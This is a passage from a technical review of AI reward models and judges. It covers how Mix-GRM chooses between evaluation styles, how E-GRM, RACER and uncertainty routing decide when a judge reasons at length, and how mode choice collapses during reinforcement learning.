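| RewardBench 2, factuality | Correctness | 55.7 | 61.8 | 65.8 |

More than half of the mixed judge's 1.6-point lead on preference comes from the precise-instructions items. There are only 160 of these, and the mixed judge got 14 more right than the breadth-only judge and 18 more than the depth-only one. After the imitation stage, it had scored lower on them than the breadth-only judge (31.9 against 33.8). Some of the lead could therefore be due to chance.

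The lead on correctness is harder to dismiss, because the mixed judge scored higher than the depth-only judge on seven of the eleven sets of correctness items and tied on another. The mixed judge may have chosen the right style for individual items within the same type. Or learning both styles may have made it better at each, in which case the benefit comes from varied training rather than from the choice. A forced-mode test would help separate these explanations, but Zhang and colleagues don't report one.

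It's also unclear how much matching styles matters when people use the judge. Zhang and colleagues used several reward models to label training data for another model, then tested how well that model followed instructions. Training with Mix-GRM's labels gave an average win rate of 12.1%, against 12.0% with FARE-8B's, a judge trained on 2.5 million examples. Mix-GRM did much better than RM-R1 at picking the best of ten solutions to mathematics problems, choosing correctly 43.2% of the time, compared with 37.7%. But neither test included the depth-only judge, which might have done just as well.

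### What the rise from 73% to 95% means

Zhang and colleagues inferred the mixed judge's style from features of its text, such as the number of criteria and certain trigger phrases. The style matched the type of task on 73% of test items after the imitation stage and on 95% after reinforcement learning. Style was not part of the reward, so they conclude that the judge learned on its own to use the right one, and they call the pairing of style and task "an inherent structural necessity discovered by the model".

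The 95% measures how often the judge followed the pairing that Zhang and colleagues chose when they built the examples, not how often it used the more accurate style. On RM-Bench's chat items, the style they chose seems to be the less accurate one. Their pairing assigns breadth to chat, but the depth-only judge beat the breadth-only judge there by 5.5 points and the mixed judge by 2.9. A judge that used breadth on all of those items would match the pairing perfectly but would probably be less accurate than one that used depth. Working out an answer first probably helps a judge catch RM-Bench's subtle errors, even when the subject is casual.

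Preference and correctness overlap in other data too. *JudgeProfile* examined 17 datasets of compared answers, and in all of them the more correct answer was preferred more than half the time. The effects of style were much less stable. The more verbose answer was preferred 79% of the time in one dataset and only 27% in another. So a judge that stops checking facts whenever an item looks like a matter of taste ignores something that people's preferences depend on.

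That inference is limited because the associations in *JudgeProfile* (2026) also depend on how each dataset's builders chose the answer pairs. Correctness and preference usually go together in the data, but this doesn't establish that people preferred an answer because it was correct.

Reinforcement learning clearly strengthened the pairing but didn't create it, since every example in the imitation stage already followed it. A stronger test would be to first train a judge on the opposite pairing, with depth for chat and breadth for mathematics, and check whether the reward reversed it. The 73% is also hard to interpret without knowing the mix of test items. If 70% of them were correctness tasks, a judge that always used depth would match on 70%.

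The judge may also have settled on the pairing too early. When reinforcement learning began, the breadth-only judge scored higher than the depth-only judge on preference tasks (69.3 against 65.9), but by the end the depth-only judge had caught up. A mixed judge that had nearly stopped using depth on these tasks would have had few chances to learn this, like the participants in the stock market game after the payoffs changed.

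A rough calculation suggests that better matching accounts for only a small part of Mix-GRM's improvement during reinforcement learning. Suppose its two styles are as accurate as the single-style judges were after imitation, and that matching rose by 22 percentage points on both types of task. Using the matching style raises accuracy by 3.4 points on preference and 2.6 on correctness, or 3.0 on average, so better matching adds about 0.7 points (0.22 × 3.0). The accuracies after reinforcement learning give almost the same result, because the advantage is then zero on preference and 6.2 points on correctness. Mix-GRM's overall accuracy rose by 3.9 points, from 71.8 to 75.7, so most of the improvement probably came from carrying out the styles better.

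### Does training on everything help?

Nobody seems to have repeated the Mix-GRM experiment independently. In the closest later work, *RM-OPD*, Su, Pan and colleagues (2026) found that training one judge on several subjects can make it worse at each. They trained separate judges for mathematics, code and safety, and another on all three, using a reward based only on the verdict, apart from a penalty for breaking the format.

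With one of the two base models Su and colleagues used, the specialists averaged 81.3 on RM-Bench, each tested on its own subject, while the judge trained on all the subjects averaged 78.7. Adding safety comparisons to the training data lowered accuracy on mathematics by about three points. Su and colleagues call this a seesaw effect and argue that rewarding only the verdict gives the judge too little information to keep different skills separate.

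This result doesn't necessarily contradict Mix-GRM's, because the two come from different comparisons. *RM-OPD* trained each specialist on only one subject, while the single-style models compared with Mix-GRM were trained on every subject and used the same style for all of them. The results could both hold if mixing subjects does some harm and matching the style to each subject makes up for part of that harm.

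Su and colleagues worked around the problem by using the specialists as teachers for a new judge. The new judge wrote evaluations, and the specialist in each item's subject scored every token, so the feedback covered the reasoning as well as the verdict. The new judge matched the specialists' average on RM-Bench. But this method needs a subject label for every training item, and an item that belongs to two subjects gets only one teacher.

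Specialising also hurt performance outside the three subjects. On ordinary chat items from RM-Bench, the judge that learned all three subjects from verdicts alone scored 58.1, slightly below the 59.4 scored by the model it started from, while the new judge scored 61.0.

### Tasks that need both styles

Zhang and colleagues warn that the sharper division between styles could make Mix-GRM rigid on tasks that call for both, such as research reports, which need sound reasoning as well as good writing. They suggest building benchmarks of such tasks and designing judges that can blend the styles instead of switching between them.

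Suppose a user asks for a report on whether to replace a gas boiler with a heat pump. Electricity costs 27p per unit and the pump turns each unit into three units of heat, so a unit of heat costs 27 ÷ 3 = 9p. Report A covers running costs, installation, noise and grants, but it multiplies instead of dividing and gets 81p. Report B has the right figure but leaves out installation and grants.

A judge evaluating for breadth might prefer A because it covers more, without redoing the sum. A judge evaluating for depth might work out the 9p and prefer B, without noticing what B leaves out. To compare the reports fairly, a judge has to find both flaws and decide which is worse, so picking the better of the two styles isn't enough.

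In *DeepResearch RewardBench*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested 19 judges, not including Mix-GRM, on research reports of this kind. The judges had to pick the best of two, three or four reports of similar length on the same question. Judges that write out an evaluation mostly did much better than those that output only a number. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose correctly in 82% of pairs, compared with 68% for the best number-only judge.

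They then examined 52 comparisons that at least two of three widely used judges had got wrong. In 33 of them (63.5%), the judges had evaluated the reports on the wrong criteria. Missing knowledge, overlooked citation errors and a preference for length or neat structure accounted for four cases each. This suggests that judges of research reports fail mostly because they use the wrong criteria, which deeper reasoning alone wouldn't fix.

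But "wrong criteria" here means criteria that differ from the benchmark's rubric. In one case, the question was whether small models learn reasoning better from a larger model's examples or from reinforcement learning. The rubric gave the most weight to explaining why the larger model's examples work better. All three judges preferred a report that scored lower on the rubric, but they hadn't been shown the rubric and had no way to account for that weighting. Like Mix-GRM's 95%, this result measures agreement with a standard that someone chose.

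The benchmark probably also understates how often judges miss factual errors. For one of its two sources of questions, the scores behind the labels reflect coverage, insight, instruction-following and readability. For the other, they reflect how many key insights a report includes. Neither set of scores directly measures whether the facts are right, so a judge that missed a false claim would often still agree with the label.

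*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) directly tested whether an AI judge catches factual errors. It paired each of 750 research reports with a corrupted copy in which three to five facts, such as names and dates, had been changed. The judge then scored both versions against a rubric. It failed to score the original higher in 13.2% of pairs when the rubric was written from the question alone, and in 6.1% when the rubric was based on specific evidence gathered for the question.

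A rubric of that kind combines some of the strengths of breadth and depth, because it can cover many aspects of a report and its criteria already contain facts to check. The judge therefore doesn't have to choose between coverage and accuracy, but a person or a system must first find the right evidence.

Another option is to run several kinds of evaluation on every item. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) combines a rubric score, an overall score and small programs that check whether an answer obeys explicit constraints. The combination beat the underlying AI judges on RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench, with no change to the judges. In the heat pump example, a program could check a word limit, but it could check the running costs only if someone had anticipated that calculation. Combining methods removes the risk of picking the wrong one, but running all of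 them on every item takes more computation.

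## Judges that reason only when they seem to need to: E-GRM, RACER and uncertainty routing

Long reasoning often takes more compute than anything else a judge does, and on many items it doesn't change the verdict. Three recent systems try to use it only on the items that need it. E-GRM checks whether several quick answers agree. RACER trains a router to predict where reasoning will be worth the compute. A third system uses a lightweight reward model and calls a stronger judge for unfamiliar items. The possible gains depend on how often reasoning corrects a wrong verdict.

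### When longer reasoning helps

RACER's developers ran a forced-mode test, which the work on RM-R1 and Mix-GRM lacks. Qwen3 models can either reason at length before answering or answer directly. In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, three Qwen3 models judged the same items in both modes, using RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons. With reasoning off, the judge still wrote a short explanation before its verdict.

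Reasoning raised accuracy from 70.0% to 78.4% for the judge with 1.7 billion parameters, from 82.0% to 86.5% for the one with 4 billion, and from 82.2% to 87.9% for the one with 8 billion. Accuracy rose most on mathematics and coding questions. It rose little on safety and knowledge questions, and fell on some of them.

Two of the published cases show how this can happen. One item required counting how many times 7 divides 50 factorial (1 × 2 × … × 50). The quick judge preferred the answer with the more detailed explanation, although that answer had counted 49 as a single factor of 7. The reasoning judge calculated the total as 7 + 1 = 8 and picked the other answer. On a medical question about testing a patient's sense of vibration, the reasoning judge focused too much on which tuning fork to use and chose wrongly, while the quick judge chose correctly. But the quick judge had again praised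 its choice for being more detailed, so it seems to have followed the same habit both times and been right by luck on the medical question.

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, compared the thinking and non-thinking modes of small Qwen3 models on RewardBench, showing every pair of answers in both orders. For the 4-billion-parameter judge, they also counted how often one mode was right when the other was wrong.

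| Category | Both right | Only reasoning right | Only quick right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.4% | 2.7% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| Hard chat | 56.3% | 22.5% | 4.0% | 17.3% |
| Safety | 81.5% | 6.2% | 2.7% | 9.6% |
| Reasoning | 79.9% | 16.6% | 1.7% | 1.9% |

Reasoning every time was more accurate than never reasoning in all four categories. A selector that always knew in hindsight which mode to use would gain only another 1.7 to 4.0 points, and some of that gain would be luck. The potential reduction in computation is much larger, because verdicts with and without reasoning matched on 74% of hard chat items and 82–96% of items in the other categories. But it is difficult to identify those items without reasoning first.

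Hard chat gained the most from reasoning, which is the opposite of what Guo and colleagues found with their direct and reasoning judges. This is probably because they had trained their direct judge to give verdicts, whereas the Qwen3 models were general-purpose. The value of reasoning depends on how well a judge already does without it, so a router tuned for one judge may be wrong for another.

On safety, giving the quick judge a rubric raised its accuracy from 84.2% to 95.3%, while reasoning raised it only to 87.7%. The safety rubrics describe a proper refusal and warn against refusing harmless requests. A judge can't necessarily work out such a policy by reasoning longer, and a router that only switches reasoning on or off can't choose to use a rubric. The comparison slightly overstates the benefit of rubrics, because the researchers wrote a separate one for each part of the benchmark.

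Jayarao and colleagues report that reasoning takes 1.5 to 2.5 times the computation for the 4-billion-parameter judge, while RACER's developers report about six times the tokens. Most of the gap comes from what each study counts. In the first study's chat category, reasoning roughly quadrupled the computation used for writing, but the total rose by only half because most of it went to reading the question and answers. Models process input tokens in parallel but generate output one token at a time, so the token ratio is probably the better guide to waiting time.

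Jayarao and colleagues also tested whether irrelevant changes altered the judge's verdicts. They swapped the order of the answers, added a claim that 90% of people preferred one of them, attached names or identities to the assistants, inserted irrelevant facts, or had another model pad the worse answer. Reasoning made the verdicts more consistent on average in every test. It raised consistency from 83% to 91% when the order was swapped and from 74% to 83% when the worse answer was padded. These figures measure consistency rather than accuracy, so a judge that always prefers the longer answer would score perfectly on the order test.

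### Asking the judge

The simplest way to choose a mode is to ask the judge. RACER's developers tried this with their three Qwen3 judges. Before each comparison, the judge received the question and both answers and output one word indicating whether it needed to reason. The output was yes on at least 99.5% of items, so the judge's accuracy and compute use were practically the same as if it had reasoned every time.

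This result is discouraging for self-selection, but the test was a bit unfair. Reasoning helps on average, and the prompt didn't mention the extra compute it takes, so "yes" was a reasonable answer to nearly every question. A judge that knew about the extra compute might have been more selective. Training a model to choose doesn't reliably solve the problem either, because the model can end up using the same mode every time.

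### E-GRM: checking whether quick answers agree

*Reason Only When Needed* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced E-GRM, which uses agreement among a judge's quick answers to decide whether to reason at length. It samples five quick answers with different randomness settings. If at least four of the five (80%) agree, E-GRM returns the common answer. Otherwise it generates several long chains of reasoning, and a small scoring model picks the best.

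The judge skips the long reasoning on about 58% of items. Xue and colleagues give this figure once for "benchmark samples" and once for MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, so it may not apply to ordinary comparisons of answers. Their measurements of computation also come from MATH.

| Version | Accuracy | Computation (trillions of operations) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full E-GRM | 78.4% | 15.7 | 2.2 s |
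| Long reasoning on every item | 75.2% | 23.4 | 3.4 s |
| Majority vote instead of the scoring model | 72.8% | 15.9 | 2.2 s |

By these figures, skipping reasoning saves about a third of the computation and a third of the time, but Xue and colleagues claim savings of 49% and 62%. They seem to have calculated the 49% by dividing the difference between 23.4 and 15.7 by 15.7. The saving should be measured against the original 23.4, which gives 33%.

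They suggest that accuracy improved because long reasoning introduces mistakes on easy problems. That may be true, but the evidence is shaky. The table reports 78.4% for a 14-billion-parameter model, but the same figure appears elsewhere in the paper for a 7-billion-parameter model on MATH and for a different set of 500 problems in arithmetic, logic and science.

On benchmarks for judges, the 32-billion-parameter E-GRM scored 91.5 on RewardBench, 79.2 on RM-Bench and 74.3 on RMB. It is about as accurate as the RM-R1 of the same size, but Xue and colleagues don't say how often it skipped reasoning on these benchmarks.

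It's also unclear exactly how E-GRM decides when to reason at length. The appendix describes a different trigger, in which the trained judge writes a single answer and E-GRM continues to long reasoning only if that answer already contains some reasoning. In that version the judge makes the choice itself, and it learned to do so from training items sorted by the agreement test.

The difference affects how much computation is needed. Suppose a quick evaluation uses one unit of computation and a reasoned one uses six, as with RACER's 4-billion-parameter judge. Five quick samples use five units per item, and reasoning once on the remaining 42% of items adds an average of about 2.5. The total of 7.5 is more than the six units per item needed to reason once on everything. Checking for agreement saves computation only if the quick answers are much shorter than in this example, or if the alternative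 is to write several long chains of reasoning for every item.

### When a judge is consistently wrong

Agreement between samples shows that a judge's answer is stable, but bias can make a wrong answer stable too. Suppose a judge's bias toward long answers makes it pick the wrong one 95% of the time on a particular item. The chance that at least eight out of ten independent samples agree on the wrong answer is 0.599 + 0.315 + 0.075, or about 99%. With E-GRM's rule of four out of five, it is about 98%. The item therefore almost never gets more scrutiny, although it is among those that need it most.

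| Chance that a single quick verdict is wrong | Wrong verdict accepted, 4 of 5 | Wrong verdict accepted, 8 of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.7% | under 0.1% |
| 50% | 18.8% | 5.5% |
| 80% | 73.7% | 67.8% |
| 95% | 97.7% | 98.8% |

Taking more samples filters out guesses but not a strong bias, and five samples are not enough to filter out guesses well. If a judge chooses between two answers at random, at least four of its five verdicts will agree 37.5% of the time, and the majority verdict will be wrong in half of those cases.

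Changing the randomness settings also fails to reveal some biases that are easy to detect in other ways. A judge that always picks the first answer will agree with itself five times out of five. Swapping the order of the answers would expose this bias, though not a preference for longer answers. In Jayarao and colleagues' test, the quick judge gave the same verdict in both orders on only 73% of hard chat items.

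Xue and colleagues didn't test E-GRM for consistent errors. They don't report its accuracy on the items where it skipped reasoning, which would be the obvious first check.

Studies of other models suggest that such errors are common. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 finance questions, mostly from professional exams, along with reworded and reordered versions. About 60% of the wrong answers had a consistency score of at least 0.8 out of 1, and most of these were identical in every version.

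Consistency was still useful in that study. Only 5.8% of the highly consistent answers were wrong, compared with 34% of the rest. Sending the least consistent 10% of answers for more scrutiny would have included 40% of the errors, about four times as many as picking the same number of answers at random. So consistency can be a good way to choose which answers get extra reasoning when only some can, even though it misses most of the errors.

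Agreement between a model's repeated answers is a less reliable sign of correctness on harder questions. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs in which models answered each question 50 times. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, reached at least 80% agreement in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. Ding also found that always using a mid-sized model worked better than choosing which model to call based on agreement.

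Both studies tested models on answering questions, not judging answers. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), two small judges scored each answer three times. Llama-3-8B gave identical scores 97.3% of the time, and Qwen2.5-7B 92.3%. But on mathematics, Llama's scores barely correlated with human ratings (0.03), while Qwen's correlated moderately (0.51). If the two were about as consistent on mathematics as they were overall, anyone relying on an agreement test would trust the worse judge more.

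### RACER: predicting where reasoning pays

A router trained on correct labels can in principle learn where a judge is consistently wrong, because the labels reveal errors even when the judge's repeated verdicts agree. RACER's developers ran each training comparison with reasoning on and off, and recorded whether each verdict was right and how many tokens it took. The router is a small neural network that takes numerical summaries of the question and the two answers, and outputs the probability of switching reasoning on.

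Its training objective is:

max over *π* of [min over *P* in *U* of E(*r*)], subject to [max over *P* in *U* of E(*c*)] ≤ *C*

- *π* is the router's policy, meaning its probability of switching reasoning on for each item.
- *r* is 1 if the verdict in the chosen mode is right and 0 if it is wrong.
- *c* is the cost of the chosen mode, and *C* is the budget. Both are multiples of the quick mode's token count.
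- *P* is a possible mix of items, E is the average over that mix, and *U* is the set of mixes that are close enough to the training data.

The router should therefore be as accurate as possible on the mix of cases where its accuracy is lowest, and stay within budget even on the mix that uses the most compute.

"Close enough" means that KL(*P* ‖ *P*₀) ≤ *δ*, where *P*₀ is the training mix and KL is the sum of *P*(*i*) · log[*P*(*i*)/*P*₀(*i*)] over the items. Suppose the training data are half chat and half mathematics, and *δ* is 0.1. A shift to 70% chat has a divergence of 0.7 · ln 1.4 + 0.3 · ln 0.6 = 0.08, so the router has to handle it. A shift to 90% chat has a divergence of 0.37 and falls outside the set.

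The algorithm approximates the worst mix by giving item *i* a weight proportional to exp((*r̄* − *rᵢ*)/*τ*), where *r̄* is the average accuracy. Items on which the router does badly therefore get more weight, especially when *τ* is small. The algorithm enforces the budget by adding a penalty for each token, which rises when the router exceeds the budget. Like the penalty on solving first in the earlier example, this makes the router skip reasoning on some items where it would have helped slightly.

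The RACER experiments used the Qwen3 judges and a pair of 8-billion-parameter Llama models, one trained to reason and one not. The Llama results show the trade-off clearly. The random policy reasons on the same share of items as RACER but picks them by chance.

| Policy | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Never reason | 67.3% | 1.00 |
| RACER, budget of 2.5 | 80.4% | 2.45 |
| Random, same share of items | 75.0% | 2.88 |
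| RACER, budget of 3 | 80.9% | 2.89 |
| Random, same share of items | 76.1% | 3.15 |
| Always reason | 79.9% | 4.12 |

At a cost of about 2.9, RACER was nearly six points more accurate than random selection. It was also slightly more accurate than always reasoning, at 70% of the cost. RACER cost less than random selection even though both reasoned equally often, so it must have tended to reason on items where the reasoning was short.

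With the Qwen3 judges and a budget of 4, RACER beat the best of three existing routers by 0.6 to 1.1 points. The comparison lacks the most obvious baseline, a rule to use reasoning only for mathematics and code. Since most of the benefit of reasoning came from those subjects, such a rule might do nearly as well.

The reported compute figures also seem to leave out the router's own work. RACER's text summaries come from a model with 4 billion parameters, which is larger than the smallest judge. This model processes text without generating any, so the extra computation is probably modest.

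### What RACER's robustness covers

A router can make more errors when the items change. RACER tested this by training a router on one dataset and evaluating it on another, with a budget of 2. When the router was trained on safety comparisons, where reasoning took 3.4 times as much computation as a quick verdict, and tested on items where it took 4.7 times as much, the version with the worst-case budget stayed within its limit but was less accurate than the versions without that protection. When the shift was towards items that needed less computation, the version that prepared for worst-case accuracy did best.

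The RACER paper recommends stronger protection for accuracy if the new items will be cheaper, and for the budget if they will be more expensive, so whoever configures the router has to guess in advance which way costs will shift. The main test on the three benchmarks used no worst-case treatment of cost and set *τ* to 1 for accuracy. With that setting, an item the router always gets wrong counts only about 2.7 times as much as one it always gets right. The good benchmark results are therefore mostly evidence that the router generalises, and only weak evidence for the full worst-case method.

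The definition of *U* imposes a more basic limit. If an item has no weight in the training data, *P*₀(*i*) is zero, and any mix that includes the item has infinite divergence, so *U* excludes that mix. The worst case can therefore change the proportions of items RACER has already seen but can't add a new kind. For instance, if the training data contain no chat answers with subtle factual errors, no mix in *U* will prepare the router for them.

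### Sending unfamiliar pairs to a stronger judge

The third system tries to detect new kinds of item directly. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues combine a cheap reward model, which compares two answers without writing anything, with DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. They trained the cheap model on about 6,800 comparisons and gave it a measure of how far a new pair lies from that data:

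*u* = √(1 + *k* · *φ*ᵀ*Σφ*)

Here *φ* is a list of numbers describing the pair, *k* is a constant, and *Σ* is a matrix that makes the result small when the training data contained many similar pairs. If *u* is above a threshold, the pair goes to R1.

This is a different signal from agreement. Suppose the cheap model compares two equally good birthday poems, and its training data contained many poems. It will have almost no preference, but *u* will be low, so it judges the pair itself. Xu and colleagues argue that a stronger judge wouldn't help much there, since people would disagree too. A pair of programs in an unusual language would have a high *u* and go to R1, even if the cheap model strongly preferred one of them.

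| Share of pairs sent to R1 | RewardBench, by uncertainty | RewardBench, at random | RM-Bench, by uncertainty | RM-Bench, at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 87.3% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| About 10% | 89.2% | 87.5% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| About 25% | 90.6% | 88.2% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| About 43% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| All | 92.3% | 92.3% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

Choosing pairs by uncertainty was more accurate than choosing them at random, whatever share of pairs was sent to R1. The advantage is smaller at equal running time, because R1 takes longer on the uncertain pairs. On RewardBench, the gap was 2.4 points when both methods sent 24% of pairs. It fell to 1.5 points when random choice sent 42.5%, which took 541 seconds, about the same as the 540 seconds for sending 24% by uncertainty.

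On RewardBench's chat items, the combination scored 98.3%, compared with 95.8% for the cheap model alone and 95.5% for R1 alone. The lead is only about nine items, but it hints that a router can beat both of the judges it chooses between.

Distance from the training data can't reveal a bias that the reward model learned from that data. RM-Bench's hardest comparisons pair a correct answer in a plain style with a wrong one in a more attractive style. The reward model got only 44.9% of these right, worse than guessing. Sending 44% of all RM-Bench pairs to R1 raised accuracy on the hard ones to 65.3%, still well below R1's own 78.9%. Many of the misleading pairs were evidently close enough to the training data to stay with the reward model. Xu and colleagues also set the threshold by hand, with no guarantee about how many errors remain among the pairs not sent to R1.

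Using the router to train another model brought a small benefit. The trained model scored 28.1 on Arena-Hard with the reward model alone, 28.5 when R1 judged about 18% of pairs, chosen at random, and 29.8 when R1 judged a similar share chosen by uncertainty. The paper doesn't report a model trained with R1 judging every pair, so it's hard to tell how much of the possible improvement the router achieved.

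Any such system also depends on the stronger judge not repeating the first judge's mistake. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), judges tend to mark a wrong answer as correct if they would have given the same wrong answer themselves. In the finance experiment, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 shared 159 highly consistent errors, about 3.5 times as many as expected if the models failed independently. A second opinion from the other company's model would not have corrected those errors.

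## Models that learn when to think, and why the choice can collapse

The most detailed evidence on how models learn to choose a mode comes from models that solve problems, not from judges. It matters for judges because developers train them by the same methods. For example, developers used the GRPO algorithm to train most of these problem solvers and to train RM-R1 to label its items. Many of the experiments ran into mode collapse, in which the model stops choosing during training and uses one mode for everything.

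### How a small lead takes over

If one mode earns slightly higher rewards on average, training makes the model choose it more often, which gives training more chances to reinforce it. The model samples the other mode less and less, so it has fewer chances to discover the items where that mode works better.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, give an equation for this loop in a simplified form of training:

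rate of change of log(*p*₁/*p*₂) = *p*₁*a*₁ − *p*₂*a*₂

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the current probabilities of two outcomes, and *a*₁ and *a*₂ are their rewards minus the model's current average reward. If there are only two modes and their average rewards differ by *d*, the right-hand side equals 2*p*₁*p*₂*d*.

In the invented example of a judge that handles 70% chat and 30% mathematics, quick judging earns an average reward of 0.480 and solving first earns 0.546, so *d* is 0.066. Suppose the judge starts with an even split and can't yet tell the two types of item apart. With a step size of 1, training goes roughly like this:

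| Updates | Share of evaluations that solve first | Groups of seven with no quick evaluation | Push towards quick judging on chat, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1% | 100% |
| 50 | 80% | 21% | 64% |
| 100 | 90% | 48% | 36% |
| 190 | 95% | 70% | 19% |
| 820 | 99% | 93% | 4% |

Quick judging is the better mode for chat throughout training. But GRPO learns by comparing evaluations within a group (RM-R1 used groups of seven), and by the end of training 93% of groups contain nothing to compare. The judge may therefore settle on always solving first, which gives 77.3% accuracy, and never learn to distinguish chat from mathematics, which would add 4.2 points. If it learns that distinction early enough, it keeps using both modes.

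Sinha and colleagues argue that collapse is unavoidable even when the rewards are equal, but that seems too strong for a choice between two modes. If both modes earn the same on average, *a*₁ and *a*₂ are zero and the equation predicts no change, although chance in sampling could still lead the model to favor one. Their argument works when the model also has a worse option. If a model gives one right answer 40% of the time, another 30% of the time and a wrong one otherwise, the average reward is 0.7. The pushes on the two right answers are 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 and 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so the more common answer's lead grows.

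d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, measured this on problems with several correct solutions. In 14 of 15 comparisons, a model with 3 billion parameters gave a narrower range of correct solutions after reinforcement learning. Before training, it solved 73 of 128 Python problems in more than one way. After one version of the training, it did so on as few as 22. Accuracy generally held steady or improved, so someone who tracked only accuracy would have missed the change.

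Their remedy is to store one correct example of each solution the model finds and keep training on all of them equally. Sinha and colleagues instead divide each reward by how often the model produces that outcome, so the model ends up producing each outcome in proportion to its reward. This prevents collapse, but it isn't a good way to choose a mode. If quick judging is right on 80% of chat items and solving first is right on 74%, a judge trained this way would judge chat items quickly only 52% of the time, even though always judging them quickly would be more accurate.

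### A model that kept three modes

Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026), in *Learning When to Think*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to begin each response with the label NoThink, Short or Long. The label is part of the model's output, so GRPO trains it along with the rest, and there is no separate router.

A wrong answer earns nothing, and a response without a label loses half a point. The reward for a right answer depends on its label and length. At 256 tokens, it is 1.25 for NoThink, 1.18 for Short and 1.00 for Long. NoThink gets the highest reward up to about 800 tokens, Short from there to about 3,000, and Long beyond that.

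During training, an answer counts as wrong if it comes after 1,024 tokens in NoThink mode or 3,000 in Short mode, so the model can't write "NoThink" and then reason at length without being marked wrong. For the first 45 of 90 training steps, Kassenaar and colleagues also forced some responses into each mode, because the original model never wrote the mode labels unprompted.

Finally, a balance term adds one third minus the mode's current share to the training signal. If 10% of responses use NoThink, a correct NoThink answer gets an extra 0.23. The term never penalises a right answer or rewards a wrong one.

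At the end of training, the model still used all three modes: NoThink for 20% of responses, Short for 32% and Long for 47%. The table compares it with the original model and with three models that Kassenaar and colleagues each trained to use a single mode. MATH-500 is a set of competition problems, and GSM8K contains easier school problems that weren't part of the training.

| Model | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 tokens | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K tokens |
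|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.796 | 4,743 | 0.831 | 1,930 |
| NoThink only | 0.668 | 1,096 | 0.757 | 336 |
| Short only | 0.727 | 2,030 | 0.756 | 440 |
| Long only | 0.802 | 4,507 | 0.837 | 1,665 |
| Chooses its mode | 0.782 | 2,810 | 0.781 | 459 |

On MATH-500, the model that chooses used 41% fewer tokens than the original and was 1.4 points less accurate. Picking at random between the Short-only and Long-only models, in proportions that give the same average length, would score about 0.751, so choosing problem by problem seems to add about three points. The model also used Long more often on harder problems, although it never saw the difficulty ratings.

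The GSM8K result is less encouraging. The model saved 76% of the tokens, but its accuracy fell by five points, leaving it 5.6 points below the Long-only model. Judging by the length of its responses, it answered nearly all of these problems in NoThink. They probably looked easy next to competition mathematics, but some needed more reasoning.

It's also unclear how stable the three-way split is. The balance term faded out between steps 60 and 85, and training stopped at step 90, so the model trained for only a few steps without it, which left little time for the split to collapse.

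### When there is nothing to learn

Kassenaar and colleagues first tried a version with two modes, Short and Long, on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 97 from 25, 4 and 3 (25 × 4 − 3). In every configuration, the model collapsed to one mode within 30 to 50 steps. It always chose Long when there was no bonus for Short, and always chose Short when the bonus was too large. Strengthening the balance term didn't help.

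The puzzles were too uniform to give the model a basis for choosing between Long and Short. Correct solutions took about 300 tokens at both difficulty levels, and more reasoning didn't help with the puzzles the model couldn't solve, so Long succeeded on practically no puzzles where Short failed. This kind of collapse doesn't reduce accuracy, because always using one mode has zero selection regret when both are equally good on every item.

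A judge may have less to learn from than a solver. Suppose working through a problem gives the right answer 80% of the time and a quick guess never does. For a solver, the two modes differ by 80 points. A judge comparing two answers is right half the time when it guesses, so its accuracy would be 90% when it works through the problem (80% plus half of the remaining 20%) and 50% when it doesn't, a difference of only 40 points.

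On Countdown, the labels also stopped matching the length of the model's responses. When the model labelled nearly everything Short, its responses still averaged about 1,000 tokens, the same as in Long. Someone who counted only the labels would have wrongly concluded that the model had learned to be brief.

*The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) reports a similar drift in three Qwen3 models trained with their thinking mode switched off. As accuracy improved, their responses became longer and more reflective. In the largest, an 8-billion-parameter model, the internal activations moved 56% of the way towards those of the original thinking mode. A forced-mode test run before such training would be a poor guide to how the modes behave afterwards.

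### Collapse to never thinking

Wang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *AdaThinking-E*, trained a model to answer questions about documents and charts either directly or after reasoning. They first taught it to write both kinds of response, then applied ordinary GRPO. The model soon stopped reasoning altogether, even on hard questions.

They blame the collapse on GRPO's averaging over length, which also affects RM-R1's labels. But this averaging strengthens both the penalties and the rewards for short responses, so it would mainly favour direct answers if they were already right more often, as they may be on easy questions. The starting point probably mattered too, because before reinforcement learning the model was thinking on only about 10% of the questions in two of the benchmarks and answering the rest directly.

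The remedy is a separate reward for the token that selects the mode, based on the entropy of the model's choice. Entropy is 1 when the model is equally likely to choose either mode, 0.47 when it chooses one mode 90% of the time, and close to 0 when the choice is nearly certain. The reward favours high entropy early in training, so that the model tries both modes on every kind of question, then gradually shifts towards low entropy, so that the model commits to one. The reward is also larger for whichever mode has been more accurate on that question.

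| Training | ChartQA accuracy | ChartQA thinking | OCR-Reasoning accuracy | OCR-Reasoning thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 87.6 | 9% | 21.6 | 10% |
| High entropy throughout | 88.1 | 76% | 23.7 | 48% |
| Low entropy throughout | 87.8 | 0% | 18.7 | 0% |
| High, then low | 89.1 | 24% | 26.5 | 62% |
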